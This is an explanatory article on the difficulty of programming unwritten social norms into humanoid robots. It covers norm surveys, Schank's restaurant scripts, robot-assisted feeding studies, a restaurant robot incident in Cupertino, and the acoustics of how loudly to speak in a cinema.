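# Why the Unwritten Rules of Everyday Life Are Hard to Program into a Humanoid Robot

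## What an unwritten social rule is, and how many there are

Social norms are informal rules about what members of a community should and shouldn't do in a particular situation. They cover how loudly to talk in a cinema, what to wear to a wedding, when to stand up at a funeral, and how close to a stranger to lay a towel on a beach. Few people learned these rules from a list, and most would have trouble writing them down. This has become an engineering problem because companies now sell humanoid robots (machines with a head, a torso, two arms, and either legs or a wheeled base) for use among ordinary people, and these robots need some way to acquire the rules.

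Several of these machines are on sale for homes in late 2026. The Chinese company PrimeBOT began delivering its first personal robots to buyers in seven cities on October 1, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had built 10,000 by early November, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. At the low end of the American market, the Nori A3 costs $1,688, according to *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026). *Have your say* (Maule) listed 1X's Neo at around $20,000 and reported that Tau Robotics hires out robot cleaners for $30 an hour in a San Francisco pilot. Xpeng's Iron robot is not yet in homes, but the company's co-president expects it to be in "one to two years", according to *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026), published in late November.

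Neo's first owners get a robot that can do only basic chores by itself, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. For anything else, such as preparing for a dinner with guests (1X's own example), the owner books a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset looks through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. Early in 2026, BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that Neo could work unaided only on tasks of about 30 seconds, and that Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, also tells customers that most tasks will need remote control. The remote employee has learned manners over a lifetime, but a robot working alone has only those its makers put in or it has picked up since.

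### What makes something a norm

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines norms with robots in mind. It defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform some action in some context, provided that enough people in the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it too. Prevalence is the paper's term for the share of people who follow the norm, and normative demand is its term for how strongly people insist that others follow it.

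Their example is a coffee shop. Many people put milk in their coffee, but they do not demand it of one another, so it is a widespread preference rather than a norm. Getting in line to order is a norm, because customers expect it of each other and object when someone pushes in. The same test separates norms from collective habits and personal goals. Counting how many people do something is therefore not enough to identify a norm. A robot that only logged what customers do might find milk and queueing about equally common, and would have no way to tell which one it could safely skip.

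Values such as fairness and dignity can guide a wide range of actions in almost any setting, whereas a norm applies to a particular action in a particular context. Knowing that fairness matters does not tell a newcomer whether the line forms at the till or at the far end of the counter. Norms also differ from laws, which are formal. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, follow a long tradition in treating norms as informal rules that communities uphold through approval and disapproval. Laws and norms can overlap, since fighting in a bar violates both, but no statute covers most of what people do there.

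Normative demand comes in degrees, which English expresses with terms such as "suggested" and "required" for actions a norm favors, and "frowned upon" and "forbidden" for actions it opposes. Malle, Bello and Scheutz found that people largely agree on how to order such terms. Demand and prevalence usually rise together, but not always. When a community's norms are changing, people sometimes keep insisting on a rule that fewer and fewer of them obey. Nearly everyone may also follow a rule with only modest demand behind it because they benefit from doing so. A robot therefore needs to estimate both demand and prevalence for each norm. It needs the demand estimate most when two norms conflict and it has to break the one with weaker demand.

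Malle, Bello and Scheutz leave punishment out of their definition of a norm. A community might follow a rule so reliably that nobody has ever had to enforce it, and the rule would still be a norm. They also distinguish behaving in line with a norm from complying with it. To comply, an agent must know that people follow the norm and demand that others follow it, and must try to follow it for that reason. A robot that is quiet in a library only because its loudspeaker is broken is therefore not complying. The difference would show if a visitor asked it the way to the exit, because it couldn't answer aloud.

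### How closely the rules stick to places

The definition ties every norm to a context. In what they describe as initial research, Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked people which prescriptions (norms to do something, as opposed to prohibitions) apply in various everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path. Of the norms people named, 95% applied to only one scene. Taken at face value, this means a robot walking from one room into another has to replace nearly all of its duties.

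The figure needs some qualification, mostly from a fuller account by some of the same researchers. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people pictures of four scenes each, from a set of eight that included a library, a cave, a restaurant and a beach. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there (prescriptions) or what one is not allowed to do (prohibitions). The researchers then took the ten most frequently named norms of each type for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 (87.5%) appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions (46%). So the rules that change from place to place are mainly those about what one should do, while many prohibitions carry over.

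A further experiment in the same paper weakens the claim of uniqueness. The researchers gave 100 people one scene at a time with a list of 14 actions. Half were norms that earlier participants had named for that scene, and half were borrowed from other scenes. People quickly and almost unanimously recognized the scene's own norms, but they rejected the borrowed ones only about half the time. Evidently, a rule that people think of in only one scene can also hold in many others. "Be quiet" is the first thing people think of in a library, but they would hardly deny that it also holds at a funeral. The 95% therefore measures which rules people think of in a scene, and it probably overstates the number of separate rules they follow. It also depends on which scenes the researchers picked, since a restaurant would share many more rules with a café than with a cave.

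The rules that come to mind still matter for a robot because, as Malle, Rosen and colleagues point out, people entering a scene will immediately think of its prescriptions and hold the robot to them.

### The table of behaviors and situations

Researchers can also map norms with questions fixed beforehand. They list behaviors and situations, pair every behavior with every situation, and ask people how appropriate each pair is. A pair such as laughing at a funeral is called a *situated behavior*, and all the pairs together form a table.

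*Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (Price and Bouffard, 1974) presented the first well-known table of this sort. In the study, 52 undergraduates judged how appropriate 15 behaviors were in each of 15 situations, filling 225 cells. The researchers took the behaviors, such as eating, mumbling, belching, arguing and sleeping, from detailed diaries that students kept for a day. Some behaviors were judged more acceptable than others across situations, and some situations were stricter than others across behaviors. But a substantial part of the variation came from the interaction of the two, so knowing how acceptable a behavior is in general and how strict a situation is in general was not enough to predict the rating for that pair.

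Recent American ratings illustrate how behavior and situation interact. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, kept the 15 situations from 1974, dropped sleeping because they argue that other rules apply to the unconscious, and extended the list to 37 behaviors. This gave 555 combinations and, coincidentally, the survey also had 555 participants. On a scale from 0 to 9, averaged over all situations, fighting scored 0.71 and drinking water 7.70. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), who used the ratings to test language models, report scores for individual combinations in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. Reading scored 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk. Most behaviors are more acceptable on a sidewalk than in a church, but reading is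 less so, presumably because a person reading while walking bumps into people or looks odd.

The largest table so far is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues ran between July 2023 and May 2024. In it, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors (among them arguing, kissing, crying, bargaining and using a mobile phone) in 10 situations (among them a funeral, a restaurant, the movies and a job interview). That makes 150 combinations per society and 13,500 cells overall, of which 13,468 have data. Most of the gaps exist because the researchers, to satisfy local ethics committees, left out the questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and those about kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

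Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) report in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* that the participants were convenience samples that included many students, and that the number of ratings per cell ranged from 1 to 217, with a median of 54. It is some reassurance that where the survey also measured broader values, such as belief in God, its results for different societies correlated with those of nationally representative surveys at between .73 and .85. The table is reliable for comparing situations, but much less so for determining what people in one particular country think of one particular act.

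### Three kinds of disapproval

Participants in the global survey also chose whether someone who disapproved of a behavior in a given situation would mainly find it vulgar, inconsiderate, or senseless. They could instead answer that no one would disapprove, or that the problem was something else. They saw kissing in a job interview as vulgar and laughing out loud in a library as inconsiderate, while reading a newspaper at the movies mostly struck them as senseless.

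To measure how much each concern depends on the situation, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in its scores across the 150 cells the behavior alone explains, and treated the rest as situational. The situational share was only 9% for vulgarity, but 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. Someone programming a robot could therefore handle most vulgarity with a short list of vulgar acts. Such a list wouldn't work for the other two concerns, because an act that nobody minds at a party may disturb everyone in a library.

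People around the world largely agree on these judgments. The researchers split the societies into two halves by how much weight they give to individual concerns such as care, compared with group concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity. Across the 150 cells, the two halves' concern scores correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lacking sense. The appropriateness ratings also follow a similar order nearly everywhere, and they vary far more between situations than between societies. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* gives the example of headphones, which people everywhere accept on the street and reject at a funeral.

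The remaining differences are related to how much a society puts the individual first. More individualistic societies (Sweden scored highest on the researchers' scale, Ethiopia lowest) are more permissive overall and more relaxed about vulgarity, but stricter about inconsiderate behavior. Scores on this scale accounted for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness among 71 societies. Someone who moves abroad can mostly rely on the rules from home, adjusting for what people there find vulgar.

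People mostly still condemn what they condemned at the start of the century. The researchers compared their ratings for 12 of the behaviors, in the same 10 situations, with a survey from 2000 to 2003. On a scale with five points between its ends, the rating for crying rose by 0.56, and it rose in all 22 societies in the main comparison. Listening to music on headphones rose by 0.48 and eating by 0.28, while flirting fell by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31. Norms did become more permissive, as the paper's title says, but only by about 0.03 of a point in the researchers' statistical model. Norms against vulgar behavior became stricter, though the researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that people may now count public vulgarity as a way of hurting others. Two surveys aren't enough to show whether these shifts were gradual or sudden. A robot following the rules of 2003 would still judge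 most combinations of behavior and situation correctly today, but it would be too disapproving of crying and listening to music on headphones.

### Counting the cells

The number of rules a robot needs depends on what counts as a separate rule, but a rough calculation shows how quickly the total grows.

The American table has 37 behaviors in 15 situations, or 555 cells, and its questions specify almost nothing about the person acting. In a real restaurant, it matters whether the person laughing is a guest, a waiter, the manager or someone passing the window, which makes four roles. It also matters which of five relationships the person has to the target of the behavior, who may be a partner, a relative, a friend, a boss or a stranger. There are also three kinds of audience, since the onlookers may be nobody, people the person knows or a room full of strangers. Including these distinctions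 gives 555 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 33,300 cells, and covering 90 societies brings the total to 2,997,000. The American survey used 555 people to fill 555 cells, so at that rate the larger table would need about three million participants.

The multipliers for role, relationship and audience are informed guesses. Malle, Bello and Scheutz say a context includes the room, the time of day, the type of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role. The calculation leaves out time of day. Contexts also divide into narrower ones. In a hospital example from Malle, Rosen and colleagues, a robot nursing assistant first learns to be quiet in a patient's room, then to answer if the patient asks a question, and then to announce itself when it brings medication.

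Three million is too low in one respect. The 37 behaviors are all things a person could do almost anywhere, and Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova deliberately left out clearly obligatory ones, such as paying the bill or dressing for a wedding. Those are prescriptions, the type of norm that turned out to be most closely tied to particular scenes.

In another respect, three million is much too high, because it counts every cell as a separate fact when the cells repeat one another heavily. The factor of 90 for societies is the least justified, given how well societies agree. The rest of the table can be reduced too. Price (1974), in *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, found that the situations in such a table fell into four clusters and the behaviors into another four, so sixteen blocks might capture much of the information in the full grid. Half a century later, Eriksson,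 Strimling and Vartanova combined ratings of how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behavior is into one index, which explained 62% of the differences in overall appropriateness among their 37 behaviors.

The global survey provides the best evidence that many norms can be compressed into a few concerns. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues took each behavior's average rating as a baseline and examined why its rating was higher in some situations and lower in others. Two concerns, inconsiderateness and lacking sense, accounted for 89% of that variance. Vulgarity and inconsiderateness accounted for 72% of the variance in the baselines themselves. This is a serious objection to the idea that norms are hard to program because there are so many of them. On this evidence, a designer could replace most of the table of ratings with a short formula that starts from how acceptable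 a behavior is in general and lowers that rating according to how inconsiderate or pointless the behavior would be in the situation.

The fit is partly built in because "no one would disapprove" was among the answers. Any cell that everybody finds harmless automatically gets low scores on all the concerns, and a cell can score high on them only if people think somebody would object. An 89% fit between "somebody would object to this" and "this is inappropriate" is therefore less surprising than it sounds. The analysis also didn't cover the factors that raise the count from 555 to 33,300. The survey included a few questions about who is acting and who is standing by, but the researchers set them aside for a separate report.

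Even if the formula holds, it requires concern scores as input, and those scores came from people. On average, 326 participants per situated behavior read the description and judged what would be wrong with it. A robot in a restaurant would have to make that judgment itself, about a case that no survey described. Whether a burst of laughter is inconsiderate depends on how late it is and on whether the couple at the next table are celebrating or have just had bad news. To judge whether an act lacks sense, the robot would have to know what people came to the place to do. The formula would save the designer from building an enormous lookup table, but the robot would have to work out, from what it can see and hear, who would mind and why.

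## The restaurant: the order of events and the part each person plays

A large part of a waiter's job is working out what each guest would mind, and why. A waiter should reach a new table before the guests feel ignored, but not while they are still taking off their coats. Depending on the restaurant, the first plate may go to the guest of honor, the oldest woman or whoever sits nearest the kitchen. An empty plate usually means that a guest has finished, and so does a half-full one with the knife and fork side by side, where people follow that convention. Even then, many waiters leave the plate until everyone at the table is done. A waiter can interrupt small talk to take an order, but probably not a quarrel or the last line of a joke. The bill goes to whoever asks for it, unless another guest slipped the waiter a card on the way in. After that, some guests want to sit for another hour without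 anyone asking if everything is all right.

Two robot waiters in 1980s Pasadena struggled just to get around the restaurant. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Disco-Blasting Robot Waiters of 1980s Pasadena*, their North American seller admitted that the robots stopped when someone crossed in front of them and got into trouble when a guest moved a chair.

A robot can also work for a guest. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, asked six people with disabilities who need some help with eating to imagine a meal out with a robot to assist them. They wanted it to lift a glass for a toast when told to, reach around a neighbor for the curry, and put a socially acceptable amount on the plate. It should check on them occasionally, preferably with a beep or a light instead of speech. They disagreed about whether it should introduce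 itself to the other guests, but they expected it to leave the initiative to its user, so it would help the user join a toast but never propose one. Because these are six people's wishes for an imaginary robot, they are better evidence of what a helper needs to know than of how well one would perform.

### The script of a restaurant visit

All of these judgments rest on knowing roughly what happens in a restaurant, in what order, and who does it. In the 1970s the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson tried to give computers this knowledge in the form of scripts. A script is a stored sequence of events and roles that people expect in a familiar setting. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, give Schank and Abelson's restaurant script of 1977 in roughly this form:

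| Part of the script | Content |
|---|---|
| Props | Tables, a menu and food, plus a bill and the money to pay it and tip |
| Roles | The customer, the owner, and a staff of waiter, cook and cashier |
| Entry conditions | The customer wants to eat and can pay |
| Scene 1: entering | Customer enters, looks for a table, decides where to sit, goes there, sits down |
| Scene 2: ordering | Customer picks up the menu, reads it, decides, signals the waiter; waiter comes; customer orders; waiter takes the order to the cook; cook prepares the food |
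| Scene 3: eating | Cook gives the food to the waiter; waiter brings it; customer eats |
| Scene 4: exiting | Waiter writes the bill, goes over, hands it to the customer; customer tips, goes to the cashier, pays, leaves |
| Results | Customer is no longer hungry and has less money; owner has more |

Each step makes the next possible, so a guest can read the menu after sitting down and order after reading it. Schank explained in *Using Knowledge to Understand* that a script also belongs to one role. The waiter needs a different script from the customer's, and a real waiter has to keep track of a dozen tables at once, each at a different stage.

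Schank and Abelson wanted scripts mainly so that a program could understand stories, which leave most things out. In one of Schank's examples, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The program matches John's arrival to the start of the entering scene, his order to the ordering scene, and the tasteless hamburger to a result of the eating step. His complaint matches no step, so Schank assigned it to a separate script for complaining, to be attached at that point. The program then adds the steps the story leaves out, so it can answer yes if someone asks whether John sat down. Lehnert's *What Makes SAM Run?* describes how SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), a program at Yale, answered questions about stories in this way.

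People largely agree on the steps of a restaurant meal. Bower and colleagues had 33 Stanford students list about 20 things people generally do when eating at a fancy restaurant. Of the 730 actions listed in total, only four appeared on just one student's list. When the researchers split the students into two halves, the number of times each half named each action correlated at .88. The most popular steps were sitting down, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. The students all came from one university and the researchers counted paraphrases as the same action, which makes the agreement less impressive. Agreement also depended on the wording of the task. When the researchers asked for boring stories about things like a lecture or a doctor's visit, the replies varied a lot, because students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures.

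Students also tended to agree about where scenes begin and end. Bower and colleagues gave 30 of them a story about a restaurant visit and asked them to mark its natural parts, if it had any. Twenty put a boundary after the guest sat down, 13 after he ordered, and 13 after his dinner arrived. A waiter normally comes or goes at these points, so a robot that could recognize them could make a decent first guess about when to approach.

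People fill in missing steps much as the program did, and they sometimes mistake the result for memory. In another of the experiments, 18 students read short stories based on scripts and wrote down what they remembered after 20 minutes. Between 19% and 31% of the actions they wrote down belonged to the script but had not been in the story. The higher figures came from students who had read two or three stories based on the same script. Such mistakes matter more for a robot waiter than for a reader, because the robot might assume that a guest who is putting on a coat has already paid.

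Apart from waiting to be seated, putting a napkin on one's lap and leaving a tip, hardly any of the 25 steps in the script, each named by at least a quarter of the students, concern etiquette. The script gives a fair idea of how common each step is (prevalence), but almost none of whether people demand it of each other (normative demand). Looking at the menu and paying the bill were both among the steps students named most often, but people would object only if a guest skipped the bill.

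### Four tables that leave the script

A buffet is the easiest departure from the script to handle. Schank allowed scripts to branch, so that in a cafeteria the customer takes the food instead of ordering it from a waiter, and the branches meet again at eating and paying. At a buffet, the script in the table goes wrong at the end of the eating scene, because the guest goes back for more. The waiter should clear an empty plate and expect the guest to fill another, whereas in an ordinary restaurant an empty plate suggests that it will soon be time for the bill. A programmer who has eaten at a buffet can add a loop for this. One of Kashyap and colleagues' participants pointed out that a robot helping a diner would also have to travel to the food.

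Suppose instead that a guest knocks over a glass of red wine during the eating scene. No step in the script covers this, and the conditions for carrying on still hold, since the food is on the table and the guest is hungry. A robot that only followed the script would therefore wait for the guest to finish eating. As Schank did for complaints, a programmer can add an extra script, in which the waiter brings a cloth and a fresh glass. But what the waiter should say depends on who spilled the wine. A waiter who spilled it on a guest apologizes and perhaps takes something off the bill, while one who saw the guest spill it draws as little attention to it as possible.

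The script fails when a diner proposes marriage. Under the script, the waiter should write the bill and go over to the table once the couple have finished eating. If one of them has just gone down on one knee, this is about the worst moment to do it. The script gives the order of the steps but not how long to wait between them, and it has no step for staying away. The roles also change. The people at neighboring tables become an audience, and the waiter may have helped with the proposal by hiding the ring in the dessert.

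A crying diner can stop the script at almost any step, for instance by not signaling the waiter. Whether the waiter should go over anyway depends on the reason for the tears, which might be bad news on the phone, a break-up at the table, or very spicy food. Someone sitting alone may welcome a glass of water and a quiet word, but someone in the middle of a break-up probably won't. Experienced waiters might well disagree about what to do, and then a programmer has no agreed step to add.

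In *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, Schank and Abelson concede that nobody can provide every possible script, and they assume that people also have more general ways of planning. A planner starts from a goal, so someone who is hungry in an unfamiliar place works out how to find food, get to it and take it. Planning would help with the spilled wine, because everyone obviously wants a dry table. It would help much less with the proposal or the tears, where the hard part is finding out what the guests want.

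### When to offer the next bite

Eating is the step of the script for which researchers have most closely studied how long a robot should wait. A robot arm can feed a person who cannot lift a fork, but it has to offer each bite after the person has stopped chewing or talking and before they get frustrated.

In *Human-Robot Commensality* (commensality means eating together), Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022) first recorded video and audio of 90 people without mobility limitations, who brought their own food and talked as they ate in groups of three. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict from six seconds of data whether a diner was about to take a bite. The network received each person's speech, gaze and posture, along with the number of bites the diner had taken and the time since the last one. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 72% for always predicting a bite.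 On a stricter measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.77.

Someone with a high spinal injury would sit largely still, so the researchers built a second version without the diner's own speech, gaze and posture. It used the two companions' signals and the diner's bite history, and scored 0.66. They conclude that the companions' behavior helps to predict when a person will eat. The experiment supports this, but the bite history probably accounts for much of the score, since timing seems to depend in good part on how long ago the diner last ate. In the full model, removing the bite history cut accuracy from 82% to 78%, while removing speech or gaze lowered it by half a percentage point or less.

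The researchers then tried the second version on a robot with 30 more people in ten groups. One person in each group sat in a wheelchair and kept their upper body still while the arm fed them melon and strawberries. The robot either used the learned timing, offered a bite every 44.5 seconds, or waited until the person opened their mouth. When asked to choose between methods, both the people being fed and their companions preferred the learned timing, but when they rated each method separately, there was no significant difference between learned timing and waiting for an open mouth. Waiting for an open mouth distracted the group more, but in that condition the robot also gave a spoken prompt before every bite, and Ondras and colleagues suspect that the voice caused the extra distraction.

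None of the people the robot fed had a mobility limitation, and people who have one may want something different. Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, interviewed ten people who rely on others to feed them and showed them one-minute videos of a robot arm at a family meal, a date and a brunch. The most popular way to ask for a bite was to press a button, which nobody else at the table would notice. Most participants disliked the idea of a robot that decided for itself when to feed them. The automatic robot in the videos waited until the user stopped speaking, a cruder rule than the 2022 model's, and participants worried that it would feed them while they were listening to someone. Better timing would address that worry, but not their objection to giving up control. A robot could perhaps address both by using the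 conversation to decide when to have a bite ready, then waiting for the user to press the button before making the last movement. Most systems still have the user start each bite, according to *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on estimating bite timing with wearable sensors.

A robot arm that delivers food at the right moment can still disrupt a meal by getting in the way. *Unintended Failures of Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) describes a comic video in which actors play out two kinds of failure. In one scene, the table is so loud that the robot can't hear its user say "Food, please," and the guests have to shush each other. The researchers call this a robot failure because the robot doesn't do what its designers intended. In another scene, the arm works as designed but stops in front of the user's face, and the friend across the table bobs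 up and down to see past it. They call this a social failure. The scenes were staged, with a hidden operator deciding when the arm delivered each bite, so they aren't evidence of how often such failures happen. They do show why a test that only counts successful bites would miss the second kind.

### The dance in Cupertino

In early 2026 a humanoid robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began dancing near diners and struck a neighboring table, sending chopsticks, tableware and condiments flying. It carried on for another minute, with sauce on its hand and a cheerful expression, while staff struggled to restrain it, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

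Both accounts of the cause come from the restaurant's side. An employee told The Mercury News that someone had pressed the "crazy dance" button by mistake in a tight space, as World Journal's *庫比蒂諾海底撈機器人 意外失控瘋狂跳舞* relays. The employee described the damage as a few drops of spilled sauce. The robot is remote-controlled and doesn't serve food; it dances, greets guests and makes gestures such as high fives. In a statement to NBC News, quoted in eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*, Haidilao denied that the robot was malfunctioning or out of control. The company blamed the limited space and said the robot was closer to the table than usual because a guest had asked for it.

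Both accounts could be true, since the guest's request could explain where the robot stood and the wrong button could explain why it moved so wildly. Either way, the robot ran a fixed sequence of movements that needed a clear floor, and it did not check for one beforehand or stop when it hit the table. In terms of the restaurant script, it had no test for its entry condition. The staff were supposed to check that the floor was clear, and they also had trouble stopping the dance. According to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, NBC News technology analyst Joanna Stern said that such a robot should have an emergency stop and that the employees in the video did not seem to know how to use it. Guests at a hot pot restaurant cook their food in boiling broth at the table, so a human dancer asked to come closer would have looked at the pot first.

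## The cinema: how loud to be

A robot has much less to do at the cinema than in a restaurant. It has to find its seat, stay there for two hours and be quiet. Microphones can measure loudness in decibels (dB), so being quiet looks like one of the easier unwritten rules to program.

The right volume changes several times in an evening. In the foyer people talk normally, and whispering would seem odd. Many keep chatting through the advertisements and stop when the film starts, although few would object if someone then whispered "I feel sick, let me out" to the person in the next seat. People laugh out loud when everyone else does, but the same laugh ten seconds later makes others turn and look. If a fire starts, whoever notices first should shout.

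These changes are easier to describe by who should hear than by decibel limits. In the foyer, a speaker's companions should hear. During the film, nobody or one neighbor should, and in a fire, the whole room should. A robot therefore has to work out who its listeners are, then speak loudly enough for them to hear but too softly for anyone else.

### A margin of 14 decibels

Finding the volume is mostly physics. The level of sound from a small source falls by 20 × log₁₀(r₂/r₁) dB between a distance r₁ and a larger distance r₂. Suppose someone whispers 0.2 m from a companion's ear, and the nearest stranger's ear is 1 m away. The ratio of the distances is 5, and 20 × log₁₀(5) is about 14, so a whisper that reaches the companion at 40 dB reaches the stranger at about 26 dB. The formula ignores reflections from the walls and ceiling, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

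Whether 14 dB is enough depends on the film. If the soundtrack is also at 40 dB, the companion can probably make out the whisper, but it reaches the stranger 14 dB below the soundtrack, so the stranger most likely misses it. If the film goes silent and the room drops to 25 dB, the stranger may well hear it. During a car chase at 80 dB, the companion might not hear even ordinary speech straight into their ear, at about 74 dB.

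Most of the margin comes from leaning over. If a robot's loudspeaker is 0.5 m from the companion's ear, the ratio is only 2 and the margin shrinks to 6 dB. A robot that can't bend sideways in its seat, or has its loudspeaker in its chest, would lose more than half the margin however well it controlled its volume. It could send the message to the companion's phone instead, but the screen would light up.

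The robot also makes noise when it isn't speaking. A person sitting still is almost silent, so the human rule never had to cover cooling fans or motors that whir when a head turns. Suppose a robot's fan produces 40 dB at 1 m. By the same formula, that is 34 dB at 2 m and 28 dB at 4 m, so people a few rows away could hear it in a quiet scene, and it would run for the whole film. If the fan sped up whenever the processors worked harder, the computation needed to follow the rule would add to the noise.

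Status lights and a glowing face would bother people for the same reason that phones do. A robot of adult height on a wheeled base may be unable to sit down, so it would block the view of anyone behind it. Once someone has thought of these problems, a designer can fix most of them by dimming the lights or parking the robot at the back. There may not be a standard to consult yet. In HRI4Humanoids' survey *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, a working group asks experts for input on robot behavior, including voice volume and "other sounds."

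### How people adjust without thinking

People manage all this without calculating, partly because of a reflex called the Lombard effect, after Étienne Lombard, the French ear, nose and throat doctor who described it in the early twentieth century. In noise, speakers involuntarily raise their voices. They also speak at a higher pitch, stretch their vowels and shift the energy of their speech toward higher frequencies, which makes the words easier to pick out.

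The Lombard effect sets in at about 43 dB of background noise. Above 55 dB, the voice rises by about 0.38 dB for each extra decibel of noise, according to *Neural dynamics and acoustic adaptations during the Lombard effect*. *Vocal plasticity in harbour seal pups* gives 0.65 dB in its review of the human findings. If the noise goes from 60 to 70 dB, the speaker therefore gets only 3.8 to 6.5 dB louder, and the voice drops by 3.5 to 6.2 dB relative to the noise. Halving the distance to the listener makes up 6 dB, which is presumably one reason people at loud parties stand so close together.

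*Noise-induced differences in the complexity of spoken language* reports that the effect is stronger when people talk with a partner than when they speak alone, so it seems to serve communication to some extent. But it doesn't closely track what the listener needs. *Sensory Attenuation of Self-Produced Feedback* gives the familiar example of someone listening to music over headphones who answers a question far too loudly, even though only the speaker can hear the music.

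In a cinema, this reflex can cause the offense people want to avoid. Someone who speaks during an on-screen explosion will raise their voice, and when the explosion ends, the whole row will hear the rest of the sentence. The Lombard effect helps keep speech above the noise, but it doesn't keep speech below the level that strangers would notice. To do that, people need to know what sort of place they are in.

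### Whether a place lowers the voice

Knowing the place might also affect behavior automatically. *The Silence of the Library* (Aarts and Dijksterhuis, 2003) tested this with 69 students, who looked at a picture for 30 seconds and then read ten words aloud into a microphone 10 cm from their mouths. One group saw a library and expected to visit it afterwards, another saw the library but didn't expect to visit, and a third saw an empty railway platform and expected to visit it.

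Students who expected to go to the library spoke at 83.16 dB on average, compared with 84.62 dB for those who only looked at the picture and 84.48 dB for the railway group. In an earlier experiment with 50 other students, those expecting a library visit also recognized words such as "quiet" and "whisper" faster. Aarts and Dijksterhuis concluded that a place can trigger its norm without any conscious decision, provided the person means to go there.

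A drop of about 1.4 dB is tiny. A listener 1 m away would get the same reduction by moving back 17 cm, and the men in the experiment were 3.2 dB louder than the women. The groups were also small, and the differences were only just statistically significant (p = .03 and p = .02).

Later work on priming, which means influencing behavior through subtle cues, gives further reason for doubt. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012), in *Priming of Social Distance?*, repeated two experiments in which plotting points far apart on graph paper had supposedly made people feel less close to their families and changed their estimates of calories, and found no sign of either effect. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* reports failed attempts to reproduce the effect of priming people with the goal of performing well. Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote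 Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, examined the published studies on reminders of money and concluded that selective publication, selective reporting or flexible analysis had distorted the results.

None of these papers repeated the library experiment, so they lower confidence in it without refuting it. A follow-up, *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003), examined whether the effect depends on a person's tendency to conform, but it comes from the same researchers and isn't independent support. People do lower their voices in real libraries, but the existing quiet or the presence of others who might look up could explain this without any automatic link between place and voice. A robot that only recognized the room would miss both the quiet and the other people.

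### Robots that change their voices

Engineers have tried several ways to make robots adjust their voices somewhat as people do. In *Read the Room*, Tuttösí, Hughson and colleagues (2022) varied the style of a robot's voice but kept its volume constant. They first had eight women with experience in improvisation, theatre or customer service play waiters and guests over Zoom while listening on headphones to the sounds of a café, a nightclub or one of four other places to eat and drink. The recordings fell into three styles: calm, bright and loud. The researchers then chose a voice for the humanoid robot Pepper to match each style. For the calm style they used its neutral voice, and for the bright style its joyful voice, which is higher, faster and more varied in pitch. For the loud style they made a slow, very high voice that imitated people speaking in noise.

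Then 120 students watched Pepper take orders in a lecture theatre, which the researchers used projections, lighting and music to make resemble different venues. On a 1-to-7 scale of social appropriateness, the neutral voice scored 5.30 in the fine-dining scene and the joyful voice 4.30. In the nightclub, the joyful voice scored 5.46 and the neutral voice 3.88. The voice that imitated speech in noise scored lower than the joyful voice in every loud setting, although it was the closest to how the actors had spoken in the nightclub. Pepper's lines were all friendly, which may have favored the joyful voice.

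These ratings are good evidence that one voice won't suit every place. But the experimenters selected each voice and Pepper sensed nothing, so the study didn't test whether a robot can choose the right voice itself. The "nightclub" was also only 60 dB, quieter than a typical shopping mall.

In *No More Mumbles* (2024), Ren, Hou and colleagues used two neural networks to choose how a robot speaks. The first analyzes the surrounding sound and predicts how annoying people would find it, on a scale from 1 to 10. The second uses that prediction, the distance to the listener, the room's echo, and the listener's hearing and command of English to set the robot's volume, speed, pitch and emphasis. The researchers trained the second network only on cases in which a listener had understood a word perfectly and found the voice reasonably pleasant.

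With 27 new listeners, the adaptive voice raised the match between the words spoken and the words listeners typed from 0.73 to 0.79 (1 would be perfect), and pleasantness from 6.27 to 6.60 out of 10. Most of the gain in understanding came in annoying noise. Someone had to enter the distance for the robot, and the test used single words.

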